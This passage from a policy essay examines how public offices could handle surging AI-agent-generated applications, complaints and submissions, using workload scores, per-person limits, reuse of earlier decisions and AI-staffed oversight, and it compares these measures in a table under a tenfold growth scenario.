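where the three *x* values are its length, its number of claims and its number of references, each divided by the typical figure. An average application scores 1. One that is twice the typical size in all three respects scores 8, and a short text can't make up for an excessive number of claims. The office also limits the total hours its reviewers work, so a flood makes applicants wait longer but doesn't make reviewers rush.

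For applications that score above a threshold, Naito considers making a verified person wait at an office, since a fee would favor the rich. The wait could be, for example, two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. A thousand oversized applications would require thousands of hours of human time, however many agents wrote them. Rich applicants could still hire people to wait. If an application were worth 333 hours of a hired person's wages, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to deter the applicant. Waiting would also be hard on disabled people and those who live far away. Naito doesn't recommend the scheme as it stands, and presents it only as proof that an office can limit its workload without judging content or charging money.

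In Naito's simulations, an office that uses both the limit and the score typically keeps up for three years longer than one that only adds reviewers. In most runs, this gain disappears if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years. These results rest on assumed growth rates, and no office has tried the score. Limits can also face legal challenges. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

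### Deciding many cases at once

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* would rather change what offices do with the requests. mySociety is a British charity that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people send information requests and everyone can read the answers. Once an office has answered a question publicly, the next person doesn't have to ask it. Work then grows with the number of different questions, which is usually much smaller than the number of people asking. An agent could even help by searching old answers before it sends a new request.

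The same approach could apply to complaints. If a thousand people complain about one faulty rule, an ombudsman can fix the rule instead of deciding a thousand cases. This works less well when each decision depends on personal facts, as with disability benefits. In those cases, mySociety accepts that offices may have to ration, but wants them to do so openly. Britain's information regulator gives priority to complaints whose resolution would benefit the public. The British Academy, which funds research, sets a minimum score and then chooses partly by lottery, which gives applicants less reason to keep polishing their proposals.

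mySociety is most concerned about processes where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as planning disputes, because both sides can keep adding submissions without making anybody better off. In a dispute over a go-kart track in Sydney, supporters using AI sent the council 3,682 submissions, against a previous record of 800. The operator boasted that their 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. At an ordinary reading speed they would take about three working days, so the claim is exaggerated unless it includes time to assess the arguments. Even so, three days of reading for one car park is a lot.

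RadicalxChange suggests software that groups similar views and looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view. To gain influence, a campaign would have to invent many people who disagree on everything else. That is harder than copying a letter, but AI can also easily generate personas with different opinions, so the software still needs checks on who sent each message. RadicalxChange has proposed a trial in five to ten congressional offices. The idea suits consultations, where officials want to know what people think, but not courts, which can't treat ten thousand plaintiffs as one opinion.

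Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas would go further and staff institutions with both people and AI. In their example, a labor department's AI audits a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI checks whether a government AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Each system would have its own stated values, such as fairness or due process, and none would supervise itself. Checking could then grow as fast as the activity being checked.

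Their essay is a sketch, and it doesn't address shared errors. Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a second system would catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than an independent check would. Giving the systems different values may not help much if they overlook the same things. The people who remain in these institutions might catch some shared errors, but the essay doesn't estimate how many people that would take.

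### What happens if agents grow tenfold

Suppose an office can close 2,000 cases a month and receives 1,600, each from a different person. Half of these people use an agent. If the number of agents grows tenfold and their cases grow in proportion, the office receives 800 + 8,000 = 8,800 cases a month.

| Measure | Cases reaching staff per month | What it needs across borders | Effect on open-weight models |
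|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each system | 8,800 | Agreement among countries that make or host advanced chips | Applies to large clusters only |
| Freeze on total computing | 1,600, rising to 8,800 in about 2.5 years | The same agreement, plus meters on chips | Applies if the chips have meters |
| 10 percent token tax | About 8,800 | Tax collection where customers live | Misses privately run models |
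| Registration and liability | 8,800 | Mutual recognition, or a bond paid in advance | Depends on businesses refusing unregistered agents |
| Two cases per verified person | 2,400 to 8,800 | A way to check foreign applicants | Applies whatever the model |
| Reusing earlier decisions | 880, if nine in ten cases repeat old questions | Nothing | Applies whatever the model |

The effect of a per-person limit depends on who sends the extra cases. If the same 800 people send ten cases each, a limit of two reduces their total to 1,600, and with the 800 people who don't use agents the office gets 2,400. That is still too many, so the office would have to allow only one case per person, and even then it would fall behind if cases became more than 25 percent longer. If 7,200 new people send one case each, the limit doesn't reduce the total, and it shouldn't if they have good claims that they previously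 couldn't write up.

Reusing decisions handles both situations, but it would not be enough after a second tenfold increase. The office would then receive 80,800 cases, and 8,080 of them would still need a person. A limit on cases per person would work however many copies there were, because the number of people grows slowly. With both measures in place, the only serious threat would be something like 80,000 new people sending one case each, and a group that large would have a strong claim to a bigger office.

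An office's own rules don't help against crimes and accidents, because those who cause them don't need the office's approval first. If agents are equally dangerous, ten times as many will cause about ten times as much harm. Liability makes their operators pay ten times as much, as long as courts can find them and they have the money. Against an anonymous operator abroad with an open-weight model, a victim's best protection may be a bank that refuses payments from unregistered agents. Chip controls could reach such an operator only if its cluster were large. Aguirre's reporting requirement starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100 chips, which is enough to run 10,000 agents at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each.
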